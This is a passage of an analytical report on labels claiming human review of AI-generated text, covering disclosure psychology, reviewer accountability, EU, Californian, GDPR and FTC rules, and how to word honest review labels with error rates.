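A disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments, which found that people could trust advice less after a disclosure and still feel more pressure to follow it. Once both sides know that the adviser stands to gain, refusing the advice means refusing the adviser a benefit. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) examines the related worry that turning down advice after such a disclosure will look like an accusation of dishonesty.

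A review label doesn't usually reveal that the reviewer has anything to gain, so the first kind of pressure probably doesn't apply, but the second might. A patient can ignore a chatbot without offending anyone, but asking for another opinion on a message that their doctor has approved by name could feel like an insult. This might partly explain why patients in the smartwatch experiment by Zhu and colleagues were less inclined to seek a second opinion when their provider had verified the results, though confidence in the provider would explain it too.

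In the 2013 experiments, people felt less of this pressure when they could decide in private or change their minds later, or when somebody other than the adviser made the disclosure. A patient reading a message at home already has privacy, and so is likely to feel less pressure than one sitting with the doctor who approved the answer.

### Knowing that somebody else will check

*Conflicted advice and second opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2015) provides the best evidence on how a forthcoming check affects the people who act before it. Clients estimated how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled after seeing only nine of them. Each client's main adviser knew the answer, 301, but earned a $5 voucher if the client guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. Some clients also heard from a second adviser, who could see the whole grid and earned money only if the client was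 accurate.

Of the 47 main advisers who knew about the second adviser, 78.7% overstated the number by at least 10, compared with 50.5% of the 99 who had no second adviser or didn't know about one. Those who knew were also more likely to say that they had tried to maximise their own payoff and cared less about helping the client.

The second opinion still helped clients overall. Among clients with two advisers, 48% came within 10 dots of the right answer, compared with 29% of those with one. Clients did about equally well whether or not the main adviser knew there would be a second.

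In another experiment, some clients could buy a second opinion for $2. Their main advisers' advice was about as biased as that of advisers whose clients were certain to receive one. The possibility of a second opinion was enough to make the original advice worse.

Sah and Loewenstein's later experiments varied the quality of the second opinion. Main advisers became more biased when they knew the second opinion was poor, but less biased when they knew it was good and easy to obtain, because a competent second adviser could expose their bias. They also held back because they worried about losing future business.

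For AI output, the company that builds and runs the chatbot is like the main adviser, and the physician who reviews its answers is like the second adviser. If the comparison holds, a thorough review should make the company more careful, since the physician will complain to it about errors. A review of 15 to 20 seconds per answer would give the company an excuse, with little risk that its errors would be exposed. The company can find out how thorough the review is, but the reader sees the same label either way.

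That comparison is a fairly large extrapolation. The main advisers in the first experiments knowingly lied for money. A software team that ships an unreliable feature because "a doctor reads everything anyway" may not think it is doing anything wrong. It would then lack the guilt that restrained some of the advisers, but it also isn't rewarded for errors. Westbrook's nurses gained nothing from mistakes either, and the prospect of a second check seems to have affected them only slightly.

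### Whether a name makes reviewers work harder

Printing a reviewer's name could counteract this, since people who expect to answer for their work may do it better. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock's review of psychological research, concluded that this happens only under fairly specific conditions. People think harder when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their decision. People tend to say what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and to defend a decision they have already committed to.

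A doctor approving a chatbot's answer knows in advance that their name will appear, which should encourage careful review, but the likely audiences are less promising. The patient usually can't judge the answer and won't ask how the doctor reached the decision. The hospital could ask, but if it introduced AI drafts to save time, the doctor can guess that it prefers approval. A specialist who audits some of the approved answers and discusses them with the doctor would be a much better audience. Cymek's monitoring experiment fits this view, since people working with partners did better when they expected individual feedback.

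*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) randomly assigned reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* to remain anonymous or to have their identity revealed to the manuscript's authors. The two groups wrote reviews of about the same quality, but 35% of those asked to be identified declined to review, compared with 23% of the others.

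Walsh, Rooney and colleagues (2000) got a more encouraging result at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. *Open peer review* reports that signed reviews were somewhat better and more courteous and took longer to write. Reviewers who signed were also more likely to recommend publication, perhaps because they didn't want to offend the authors. A named doctor reviewing a chatbot's drafts has less reason to be lenient, because there is no author to offend, unless a colleague is responsible for the chatbot.

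Journal reviewers write a report, and the authors and editor may notice if it is careless. When a doctor approves an AI answer by tapping Yes, there is no report to examine. Showing the doctor's name beside a tick identifies someone to blame if the answer turns out badly, but it doesn't show whether the doctor checked the answer properly.

### When a name mainly moves the blame

Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people can be held responsible for the failures of automated systems they had little control over. The term compares the human operator, who absorbs the blame and protects the system, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

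Experiments on self-driving cars give some support to this idea. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to judge hypothetical accidents in cars where a human and a machine shared control. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. The AI and the doctor also both make mistakes when a doctor approves a wrong AI answer. People might judge that case differently, since a driver has seconds to react and a doctor could in principle take as long as necessary.

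If blame does move to the reviewer, the publisher has less reason to be careful, even without moral licensing. If each wrong answer costs a publisher $1,000 in complaints, compensation and lost business, a $6,000 audit that prevents ten wrong answers saves $10,000 and is worth paying for. If naming the reviewer shifts half of each loss to the reviewer, the same audit saves the publisher only $5,000, and a publisher interested only in profit would cancel it. Laws that reward publishers for claiming a review can have a similar effect.

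The reviewer now has more reason to be careful, but may not be able to make up for the safeguards the publisher has cut. A doctor reviewing a hospital chatbot's answers can read each one more slowly if the hospital allows the time, but usually can't commission an audit, correct the chatbot's source documents or stop it from answering questions about drug doses.

Doximity's arrangement for PeerCheck divides the responsibility differently. The physicians' names appear with the answers they review, but the company promises them that they will bear no liability and takes responsibility for what it publishes. Reviewers therefore risk only their reputations, which may make some of them less thorough. The company remains responsible for the errors they miss, so it still has a reason to look for them.

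## What the law requires of a claim of human review

Doximity chose to take responsibility for the answers its physicians review. In the European Union, a publisher that takes responsibility for reviewed AI text may be exempt from telling readers that AI wrote it. This rule is in Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and has applied since 2 August 2026.

Under the article, anyone who uses AI to generate or alter text published "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" must disclose the text's artificial origin. The exception is text that has been through "human review or editorial control" and for which a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) quotes the article in full.

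Public interest is a broad category that includes politics, public health, consumer safety and the economy. An AI-written article on a hospital's public website about recovering from cataract surgery would probably count. A chatbot's reply to one patient would not, because nobody has published it.

### What counts as review in the EU

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, cover these rules but are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The guidelines define human review as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and does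 so in practice.

A spell-check, an automated review, merely having an editorial policy, or a cursory approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the substance does not count as human review. If a public article said "You can take a head bath after 10 days", a reviewer would at least have to compare the 10 days with the hospital's written guidance. Correcting the grammar or skimming the sentence for anything odd would not be enough.

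In one of the Commission's examples, a public safety warning needs no AI label when AI writes it and a public official approves it, under the responsibility of the civil protection agency. In another, AI-generated articles do need a label when another AI system reviews and edits them and a human editor then gives them only a superficial grammar check. The first example leaves unclear how much review is required, because the Commission mentions only the official's approval. An official who approves a flood warning in ten seconds may have done no more than an editor whose cursory approval doesn't count.

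The exception also no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after an editor has approved a text. CataractBot's process would probably not qualify if a hospital used it for public articles, because GPT-4 rewrites the answer after the doctor has corrected it. The rule applies even where AI makes such changes reliably, but it ensures that a person has checked the version that readers see.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The European Commission wants the public to be able to find the name and contact details of whoever holds it, but accepts a website's terms and conditions as a place to put them. An AI disclosure label can't go there because, as the Commission notes, users often don't read terms of use. The responsible party can be the publishing company, so readers may never learn who reviewed the text or what that person knows about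 the subject.

Accepting responsibility is not enough without a review. Space Daily's publisher says its named contributors take responsibility for their work, which might satisfy the second condition. But the Space Daily article opened with a leftover sentence from the AI model, which suggests that it would have failed the first.

### How a publisher shows that it reviewed a text

Independent experts wrote the code of practice to help companies comply, and the European Commission describes it as voluntary. News organisations that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other companies that sign must have a policy for human review or editorial control. The policy must identify who holds editorial responsibility and outline the procedures and staff that make the review adequate.

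Signatories to the code don't have to document individual reviews. An authority that investigates a suspicious article may therefore find a responsible editor and a description of the process, but no record of what anyone did to that article. The Commission has said that an editorial policy alone doesn't satisfy the law, yet the code doesn't require records showing that a publisher did more than adopt one. This may be because keeping a record of every review would burden small publishers.

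The staffing overview could still indicate how thorough the review can be. If two editors each work eight hours a day and the site publishes 400 AI-written articles daily, they have 2.4 minutes for each one, which is enough to read a short article but rarely enough to check its facts.

According to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*, the Commission and the European AI Board accept the code as a way to demonstrate compliance. Authorities will focus on whether signatories have followed it, while companies that haven't signed can expect to provide more detailed information. Signing does not conclusively prove compliance, so an authority could still find that a signatory's reviews were too superficial.

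Breaking Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for small and medium-sized companies). Whether this deters token reviews depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a proper fact-check costs €50 more than a skim and a publisher puts out 10,000 articles a year. Skimming then saves €500,000 a year. If the likely fine is €2 million, skimming is cheaper unless the chance of a fine is above 25% a year, leaving aside damage to the publisher's reputation. Without records of individual reviews, the chance could be much lower than that.

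### What readers no longer have to learn

Under the exception, a publisher does not have to tell readers of a reviewed article that AI wrote it or that a person checked it. If the editors do check the text, the note under Klara Indernach's articles in Express, which explains the use of AI and names the responsible editor, goes beyond what Article 50(4) requires.

The exception also changes what an AI label implies. If publishers label public-interest text only when they have to, a label means that the text didn't get an adequate review or that nobody took editorial responsibility for it. The label then works rather like CataractBot's question mark. Few readers will know this, because the official EU icons identify content as "AI generated" or "AI modified" and don't mention review. Under the European Commission's code, disclosure isn't meant to tell people how trustworthy the content is.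 The inference is also wrong whenever a cautious publisher labels reviewed text.

The case for the exception is that readers need somebody to take responsibility for a text more than they need to know how it was produced. Newspapers, for example, don't usually tell readers which articles began as press releases. *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, from the UK press regulator IPSO, makes a similar argument. It applies the same accuracy rules whatever tools a journalist used and leaves responsibility with the publisher.

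An AI label can also mislead. Readers who see one tend to assume that AI did all the work, and in the Chinese experiment with posts about food and health, a notice about AI lowered people's ratings of accurate posts. The same notice on a carefully checked article could make readers doubt it without good reason. Letting publishers avoid the label by reviewing their text also gives them an incentive to pay for review, which they would lose if every AI text had to be labeled.

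The case against is that a weak review lets text go out without an AI label just as a thorough one does. The Commission's guidelines set a minimum for what reviewers do, but not for the share of errors they catch. The earlier calculation for review labels also applies to text with no label. Suppose readers catch 40% of errors in text with an AI label and 10% in text without one. The reviewer then has to catch at least a third of the errors, or readers will act on more of them than if the text had gone out unreviewed with its label. Some of the reviewers in the experiments described earlier caught less than a third.

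AI labels may not make readers much more alert, though. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people recognised flawed arguments about as well with no label as with an AI label, but did much worse when they thought a human had written the comments. This suggests that omitting the label does little harm on an anonymous website, where readers may already suspect AI, but does more harm when the text carries the name of a journalist they trust.

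### Patient messages in California

Patients are especially likely to assume that a person wrote a message from their doctor. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must say so and explain how to contact a person. Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025).

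An early version of California's AB 3030 allowed a disclaimer to mention that a healthcare provider had reviewed the message. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024) then proposed requiring that mention in written messages, so that patients would learn about both the AI and the review. The committee wanted disclosure to help patients apply "an appropriate degree of skepticism" to the instructions they receive.

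The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) lists the exemption for reviewed messages among the changes in the 27 June version. In August, the state's hospital and medical associations announced they were neutral on the amended bill. In their letter, *AB 3030 (Calderon)*, Farouk and Soares (2024) acknowledged that patients want to know whether messages came from their doctors or from AI. Under the exemption, patients don't have to be told this if a doctor has approved the AI's draft.

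The law doesn't define "read and reviewed". A doctor who approves a message without reading it clearly doesn't qualify, but one who spends 21 seconds reading a draft of about 60 words might. Unlike the EU guidelines, the law doesn't expressly require fact-checking, and the reviewer doesn't have to be the patient's own doctor or a specialist in the subject.

Enforcement is also difficult. The Medical Board of California can discipline physicians who break the law, but patients who don't know that AI wrote a message are unlikely to complain that nobody reviewed it. The board expected complaints to add only minor costs.

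The exemption avoids the loss of trust that an AI label can cause, but it may do so by giving patients a false impression. Patients may assume that a doctor wrote an unlabelled message with the doctor's name on it, and the same mistaken belief raised trust in the experiments by Reis and colleagues. UC San Diego Health tells patients about both the AI and the reviewer, which is more than California requires for messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed.

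California's *AB 489* prohibits AI systems from misrepresenting themselves as licensed healthcare professionals and lets licensing boards take action against the companies behind them (California Senate, 2025). The law firm Hooper Lundy (2025) explains that the ban extends to phrases suggesting that a licensed human is providing the advice. A chatbot that described its answers as "from our doctors" could therefore violate it. The ban less clearly covers a false claim that answers were "reviewed by our doctors", because that label can still admit that AI wrote them.

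### Decisions about people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also makes a legal protection depend on whether a human was involved, but it concerns decisions about people. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit. The right has exceptions, such as when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, but people can then usually ask for human intervention and contest the result.

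If a person plays a meaningful part in the decision, it is no longer solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. Organisations therefore have an incentive to add a reviewer who changes nothing. In guidance they revised in 2018, EU data protection authorities wrote that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

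In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice ruled that an automated credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it when choosing whether to grant a loan. Having a loan officer at the end of the process therefore doesn't necessarily keep the score outside Article 22.

The GDPR test is about the reviewer's influence, which is hard to infer from approval rates. If 2% of an AI's decisions are wrong and a reviewer catches half of the errors without overturning any correct decisions, the reviewer still approves 99%, close to the 100% of a reviewer who approves everything. An authority would have to ask what information the reviewer had, how long they spent, and what happened when they disagreed with the AI.

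### Claims of expert review in advertising

These European and Californian rules mostly determine when an organisation can use AI without disclosing it. American consumer-protection law matters more when a company advertises that an expert has checked its product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices and publishes guidance on how that ban applies to endorsements.

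Under the FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising*, an expert who endorses a product must have the expertise described in the advertisement and must have used it to evaluate the product. The evaluation must be at least as extensive as someone with the same expertise would normally need to support the conclusion. A stronger claim therefore requires more work. "Physician-verified" suggests that a physician has established that the answer is right, which requires much more than "checked for spelling." A fifteen-second review might be enough for advice about washing hair but would be hard to defend for an unfamiliar drug dose.

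In one of the FTC's examples in the US federal regulations (eCFR), a pharmaceutical company pays a dermatologist to post about an acne treatment. The dermatologist calls it "clinically proven" after receiving a write-up of a study with serious flaws. The dermatologist is liable because an expert should have recognised the flaws, and the company is liable too. A physician who endorses an AI service's answers because their citations look convincing could face a similar objection. Doximity's promise that its reviewers will bear no liability might protect them from some costs, but a private promise doesn't prevent a regulator from taking action.

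A disclaimer may not make up for an exaggerated claim. The guides in the eCFR describe tests of advertisements with testimonials from satisfied customers, in which even a prominent warning such as "Results not typical" didn't adequately correct the impression that other customers could expect the same results. By analogy, adding "AI can make mistakes" to an answer marked "physician-verified" might do little to correct the impression that a physician has confirmed it.

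The guides apply to advertising, so they would fit a web page promoting an AI service as physician-reviewed better than a hospital's message to one patient. The general ban on deception is broader, and the FTC has used it against a company that claimed to carry out checks it had skipped.

### The checks that TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe, the company whose privacy seals Edelman studied, told the public that it recertified every company with its seal each year. In November 2014, the FTC accused it of failing to carry out more than 1,000 of these annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and stop misrepresenting its certification process, and the FTC (2015) made the settlement final the following March.

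TRUSTe responded that the missed checks made up less than 10% of its recertifications in that period, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. If so, it faced a charge of deception despite carrying out more than 90% of them. A hospital would be making the same kind of false claim if it put a green tick on every chatbot answer when doctors had read only 90% of them.

The FTC charged TRUSTe with skipping checks, not with doing them poorly, although Edelman had found the seal a poor guide to which sites to trust. If TRUSTe had checked every company every year, as it promised, this charge would have failed even if its standards were lax. Similarly, a review label can be truthful about the process even if the reviewer misses most of the errors.

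The payment came to less than $200 for each missed recertification. If a recertification cost more than that, skipping it was cheaper even after the settlement, ignoring legal fees and lost business. Repeating the offence could have cost far more, with a penalty of up to $16,000 for each violation of a final order.

The settlement also barred TRUSTe from giving other companies the means to mislead people, for instance by supplying inaccurate sample text. TRUSTe had given clients text that described it as a non-profit, and didn't make them update the text after TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008. Software companies that supply review labels could face a similar problem. If a template automatically adds "reviewed and edited by" and a doctor's name to messages the doctor never edited, the hospital is making a false statement that the software company wrote.

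### A lawsuit over experts who reviewed nothing

A 2026 lawsuit concerns Grammarly, a writing assistant whose "Expert Review" feature gave users AI-generated comments on their work. No expert had reviewed anything, but Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that the company attributed the feedback to "subject matter experts", including the novelist Stephen King and the psychologist Steven Pinker, apparently without asking any of them.

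The investigative journalist Julia Angwin, whose name the tool also used, sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman Platform, on 11 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026) reports that she is seeking to represent others in the same position. According to Ticong's *Grammarly Sued Over AI Feature That Used Real Experts’ Names Without Consent* (2026), the suit alleges that the feature gave the impression that the professionals it named were personally reviewing users' work. Grammarly has withdrawn the feature.

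The feature had AI comment on human writing, whereas usually a human reviews AI output. The lawsuit also centres on the experts' rights over their names, not on whether the tool misled its users. If Angwin wins, companies will have more reason to ask experts before using their names, but that wouldn't help a patient whose doctor agreed to appear beside every answer and reviewed none of them. The patient would have to find out that the review hadn't happened, then rely on consumer-protection or medical law.

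## How to disclose a review honestly

The label "reviewed by a physician" can be true even if the physician missed most of the errors. An honest label must be true and should also lead readers to rely on the answers about as much as the review warrants, which depends on how much error remains after it.

A false label can't meet this standard, even if it happens to make people rely on the AI the right amount. A hospital with an accurate chatbot might invent a reviewer so that patients stop ignoring good advice. That would be a lie, and patients would trust the invented reviewer just as much if the chatbot got worse.

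A true label can mislead readers when they draw conclusions it doesn't support. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each of 7,579 Americans a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. Some labels described how the image was made, while others warned that it was false or could mislead people. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, although AI can illustrate a true claim as easily as a false one. On average, participants said every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the post was true.

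"Reviewed by a physician" also describes a process, so readers will probably draw conclusions about accuracy from it. If readers need to be careful, it seems safer to tell them why. In the second experiment, belief fell most, by 0.34 standard deviations, when the label mentioned both the use of AI and the risk of being misled. But every image in these experiments was misleading, so the results can't show whether any label helped people tell true posts from false ones.

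### What to put in the label

An honest label can give the reviewer's name, their relevant competence and how much of the output they read. It can list what they checked, what they didn't check and what they changed. It can identify the version they approved and give the error remaining after review, if anyone has measured it.

A disclosure of human review is most useful when it names the standard the reviewer used. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes an economics course at a UK university where a teaching assistant checked AI-generated podcasts, FAQs and study guides before students received them. The AI worked only from documents the lecturer had uploaded, which made the checking manageable. The teaching assistant checked that definitions matched the slides, that diagrams used the course's terms and that the documents supported the quiz answers.

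That work would justify the label "checked against the course slides and readings". The actual label, "AI-generated and academically verified", was broader and could suggest that someone had also checked the readings for mistakes. In interviews and feedback from 36 students, the label gave them a reason to use the materials, but they still did their own checking. This is encouraging, but no group received the same materials without the label for comparison.

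The table below rewrites "Reviewed by an expert" for a chatbot's answer about washing hair after cataract surgery. The doctor and the figures are invented.

| Added fact | What it should change in the reader's mind |
|---|---|
| "Dr Rao, a cataract surgeon, …" | The reviewer knows about eye surgery, though not necessarily about diabetes tablets |
| "… read this whole answer …" | A person saw this text, and didn't just check a sample of the chatbot's answers |
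| "… and checked it against our surgery leaflet." | The number of days should match the leaflet, but any mistake in the leaflet remains |
| "Dr Rao has not seen your medical records." | A patient with complications or unusual medicines should ask someone |
| "Dr Rao changed 10 days to 14." | The reviewer was able to overrule the AI, and earlier advice of 10 days no longer applies |
| "Checked on 3 March 2026." | The review doesn't cover later changes to the answer or the leaflet |
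| "In our last audit, 3 in 100 answers reviewed this way were still wrong." | The answer is probably good enough for washing hair, but a riskier decision may need another check |

The full statement runs to 50 words, which is probably longer than the answer. A patient mainly needs the facts that affect what they should do next, so a shorter version could be:

"Dr Rao, a cataract surgeon, checked this AI answer against our surgery leaflet but not your medical records. About 3 in 100 answers checked this way are still wrong."

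The hospital could put the date and the correction behind a link, except that answers patients may reread months later should display the date, since it matters most there. The correction is more useful to a colleague who will check the answer again. If the reviewer made no changes, saying so wouldn't help much, because a reviewer who found nothing wrong and one who barely looked would both leave the draft unchanged.

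The label could also give the time spent on the review, but the error rate is more informative because few patients know how many errors a surgeon catches in 15 seconds. If the hospital has never measured the error rate, it can say so.

If auditors found 9 errors in 300 reviewed answers, the best estimate of the error rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 5.6%. An average can also hide large differences between subjects. Suppose 900 of 1,000 reviewed answers concern washing and 1% of those are wrong, while the other 100 concern medicines and 21% are wrong. The overall rate is 3%, but a patient asking about medicines faces seven times that risk. When rates differ this much between subjects, the hospital should report them separately.

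### Levels of assurance in auditing

Auditors word their conclusions to show how thorough a check was. For reasonable assurance, which US public companies need for their financial statements, the auditor does enough work to give an opinion that the information is fairly stated. For limited assurance, the auditor does much less work and reports only that nothing came to their attention suggesting a serious misstatement. Similarly, a doctor could truthfully write "I noticed no errors" after skimming an AI's answer, or "I confirmed the facts" after looking everything up.

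In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers understand the difference between reasonable and limited assurance. The participants were 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors. They read a fictional electronics company's water-use figures with an auditor's report that gave either reasonable or limited assurance. The limited-assurance report described the review as "substantially less in scope" than a full examination.

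On a scale from 1 to 11, the auditors' average confidence in the figures was 7.52 with reasonable assurance and 5.80 with limited assurance. The students' averages were 7.38 and 6.49. The students noticed the difference, but their confidence fell only about half as much as the auditors'. Unlike ordinary readers, the students also had to answer questions about the level of assurance correctly before they could continue.

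The auditors' confidence is only a rough guide to how much confidence the figures deserved, since nobody measured how many errors each kind of check leaves behind. The evidence that the two groups reacted differently is also fairly weak, because the p-value was 0.042 in a one-sided test and would be about 0.08 in a two-sided one.

Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether readers notice the level of assurance. *Too Good To Be True* (Baier, Göttsche and colleagues, 2021) cites one in which shareholders recognised different levels and another, with 126 students, in which the level had no significant effect on credibility.

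Baier and colleagues tested a different detail, disclosing which topics in a company's sustainability report an auditor had checked. In an earlier analysis of 61 assurance statements, 87% covered only part of the report. Some participants had to read the assurance statement to learn which topics the auditor had checked, while others saw visual marks beside those topics throughout the report.

When the auditor had checked more of the important topics, people found the report more credible if the checked topics weren't marked, but less credible if they were. Baier and colleagues think that readers mistook the marks for an attempt to mislead them, and advise companies to be less explicit about which topics were checked.

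That advice may suit a company that wants to look credible, but it is poor advice for an honest label. Checked topics are marked so that readers can rely on them more than on the others. A rating of the whole report's credibility can't show whether the marks did that. The experiment does show that publishers can't assume readers will reward them for being specific.

Another advantage of auditing is that international standards define the two levels, so "limited assurance" means roughly the same thing in different companies' reports. "Physician-reviewed" has no such standard. A shared scale for AI review is possible, since short ratings of evidence as "high" or "low" quality are already widespread in medicine and climate science, according to *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*. But judging by the MBA students, readers might still rely too much on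 the lower level, even when its limits are stated explicitly.

### Why longer labels can fail

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested short and long disclosures on news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Participants first read four articles with no disclosure, then eight more with either a single line about the use of AI or a paragraph. The paragraph listed what the AI had done, stated that human journalists or editors had reviewed the article, described the outlet's commitment to transparency, and gave an address for reporting errors.

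| Disclosure | Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | Chose to see the article's source | Would subscribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 31% | 50% |
| One line | 10.2 | 42% | 44% |
| Paragraph | 9.2 | 46% | 28% |

The paragraph-long disclosure lowered trust in lifestyle articles but barely changed trust in political ones. The overall fall in subscriptions narrowly missed statistical significance. Even so, 22 of the 34 people in the analysis preferred the paragraph to the single-line disclosure, often because it seemed more transparent.

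Only 16 people saw the single line and 18 the paragraph, so the results are imprecise. The articles without a disclosure always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the differences between articles. The participants' greater interest in sources might be a benefit, because readers who look at a source can catch errors. But most said they looked because the topic interested them, and fewer mentioned trust.

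The paragraph was also a poor example of a detailed review label, because much of it concerned the AI's tasks and the outlet's principles. It didn't name the reviewer, identify the facts they had checked or estimate how many errors remained. The experiment therefore shows that a longer disclosure can reduce trust, but not whether a precise account of the review would.

The single line had a different problem. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports eye-tracking results that seem to come from the same 34 people. Readers' eyes rested on the page for longer and moved around more with the single line than with the paragraph or no disclosure. The researchers suggest that a brief mention of AI makes readers search the article for signs of it. Readers who look for sentences that sound like AI are making an extra effort, but they aren't necessarily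 checking facts.

Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, also tracked people's eyes, this time with 60 pupils at a high school in Henan, China. Some pupils saw news posts with the label "Image is AI-generated". Others saw a longer label that also said the AI had learned from a large number of images and asked them to "carefully discern". Pupils looked at the posts for an average of 2.5 seconds without a label, 2.8 with the short label and 2.3 with the longer one.

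The short label reduced trust in the news, and the longer one made pupils less willing to share it. Half of the posts contained fake news, so some of this caution was justified. But knowing that an AI learned from many images doesn't help pupils decide whether a particular story is true. The three groups were also small, with 54 usable questionnaires in total.

Neither experiment gave people details that would help them judge a review. The experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues came closer. In those, trust recovered when people learned that an eye doctor had assessed the images before seeing the AI's diagnosis. So readers can respond to a relevant detail about how a person worked, at least when it is easy to understand.

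People have to read a disclosure for it to inform them. In the news experiment, 6 of the original 40 participants didn't notice or read the disclosure in at least one session, although the researchers had told them to read it before the article. Several others compared it to the cookie notices that people accept without reading. Prajod (2026) warns in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* that a long disclosure can make a news outlet look transparent even if hardly anyone reads it.

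Many participants suggested a short label with an icon that readers could click for more. This would suit both hurried and curious readers, but most people may never click. The first line should therefore state the main limit on the review, such as "not checked against your medical records". Anyone who reads only that line will then, if anything, be too cautious. If the hospital instead put "checked by a surgeon" in the first line and the limit behind the icon, most patients would see the reassurance without the limit.

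Another suggestion was a badge for responsible AI use, similar to the labels on organic food. A badge is easy to notice, but like CataractBot's green tick, it doesn't show what the reviewer did.

### Giving readers the evidence

A publisher can also show readers the source of an answer and let them check it themselves. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 Americans, who judged 15 AI answers about articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could open the full article, and another saw the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer. The third saw an explanation from what the instructions called "a different AI" that would check the answer.

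Irons and colleagues report how often people accepted the answers and how often their judgements were right. These figures are enough to work out how many errors people caught. If w is the share of wrong answers that people accept, then with 30% of answers wrong,

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3(1 − 2w).

People who could open the full article accepted 71.5% of answers and judged 85.7% correctly, so they accepted about 26% of the wrong answers (w) and caught the other 74%. The table gives the same calculation for each group.

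| What people could see | Average time per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 91% | 74% | 86% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 84% | 81% | 83% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 41% | 81% |

People who saw the AI explanation missed more than half of the errors, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three methods. Because most answers were right, accepting nearly all of them still gave these people a respectable score. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might therefore have concluded that the three methods worked about equally well.

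The AI explanation resembles a review label in that people believed a second checker had looked at the answer. But it also contained arguments, and the researchers had instructed the second AI to justify the answers, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes objected anyway. A short label such as "reviewed by a physician" might have a much smaller effect.

The results for the articles and paragraphs are promising, but they apply only to people who used that material. The researchers left out cases where participants hadn't opened it, and ordinary readers may often not open it either. Many of the errors were also easy to spot with the source at hand, such as placing a study in Canada instead of Scotland. A patient who compares an answer with the hospital's leaflet could easily see that 10 days should be 14, but might not notice that both left out a warning.

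### Choosing between the options

A bare label such as "reviewed by a physician" is quick to read and may be enough if few errors remain after review. If many remain, the label gives readers no reason to be careful and no indication of where to look. A detailed label can help with both, and seems most useful to a professional who will check the output again and needs to know what the first reviewer skipped. There is little direct evidence that a detailed label works better than a bare one for patients.

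Publishing an error rate is the only option that lets readers judge how much to rely on the review. But the rate costs money to measure and goes out of date when the AI or the reviewers change. Publishing it can also put an honest hospital at a disadvantage. A patient who sees "3 in 100 are still wrong" at one hospital and "physician-verified" at another may choose the second, even if its answers are wrong twice as often. Requiring all hospitals to publish their rates would remove that disadvantage.

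Some readers may also struggle to apply an error rate to the answer in front of them. Knapp and Stelzeneder (2026) offered some participants a slider to help them judge whether an envelope was empty. The slider combined a sender's message with the participant's guess about how many senders were dishonest, and showed the probability that the envelope was empty. A hospital could offer a similar tool for its answers, but most patients would probably find a plain "3 in 100" easier.

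Showing the source works best when readers have the time and knowledge to use it. For example, it works better for a question about how many days to wait than for one about whether two drugs interact. It also works well with a short label, which can direct readers to the part that most needs checking.

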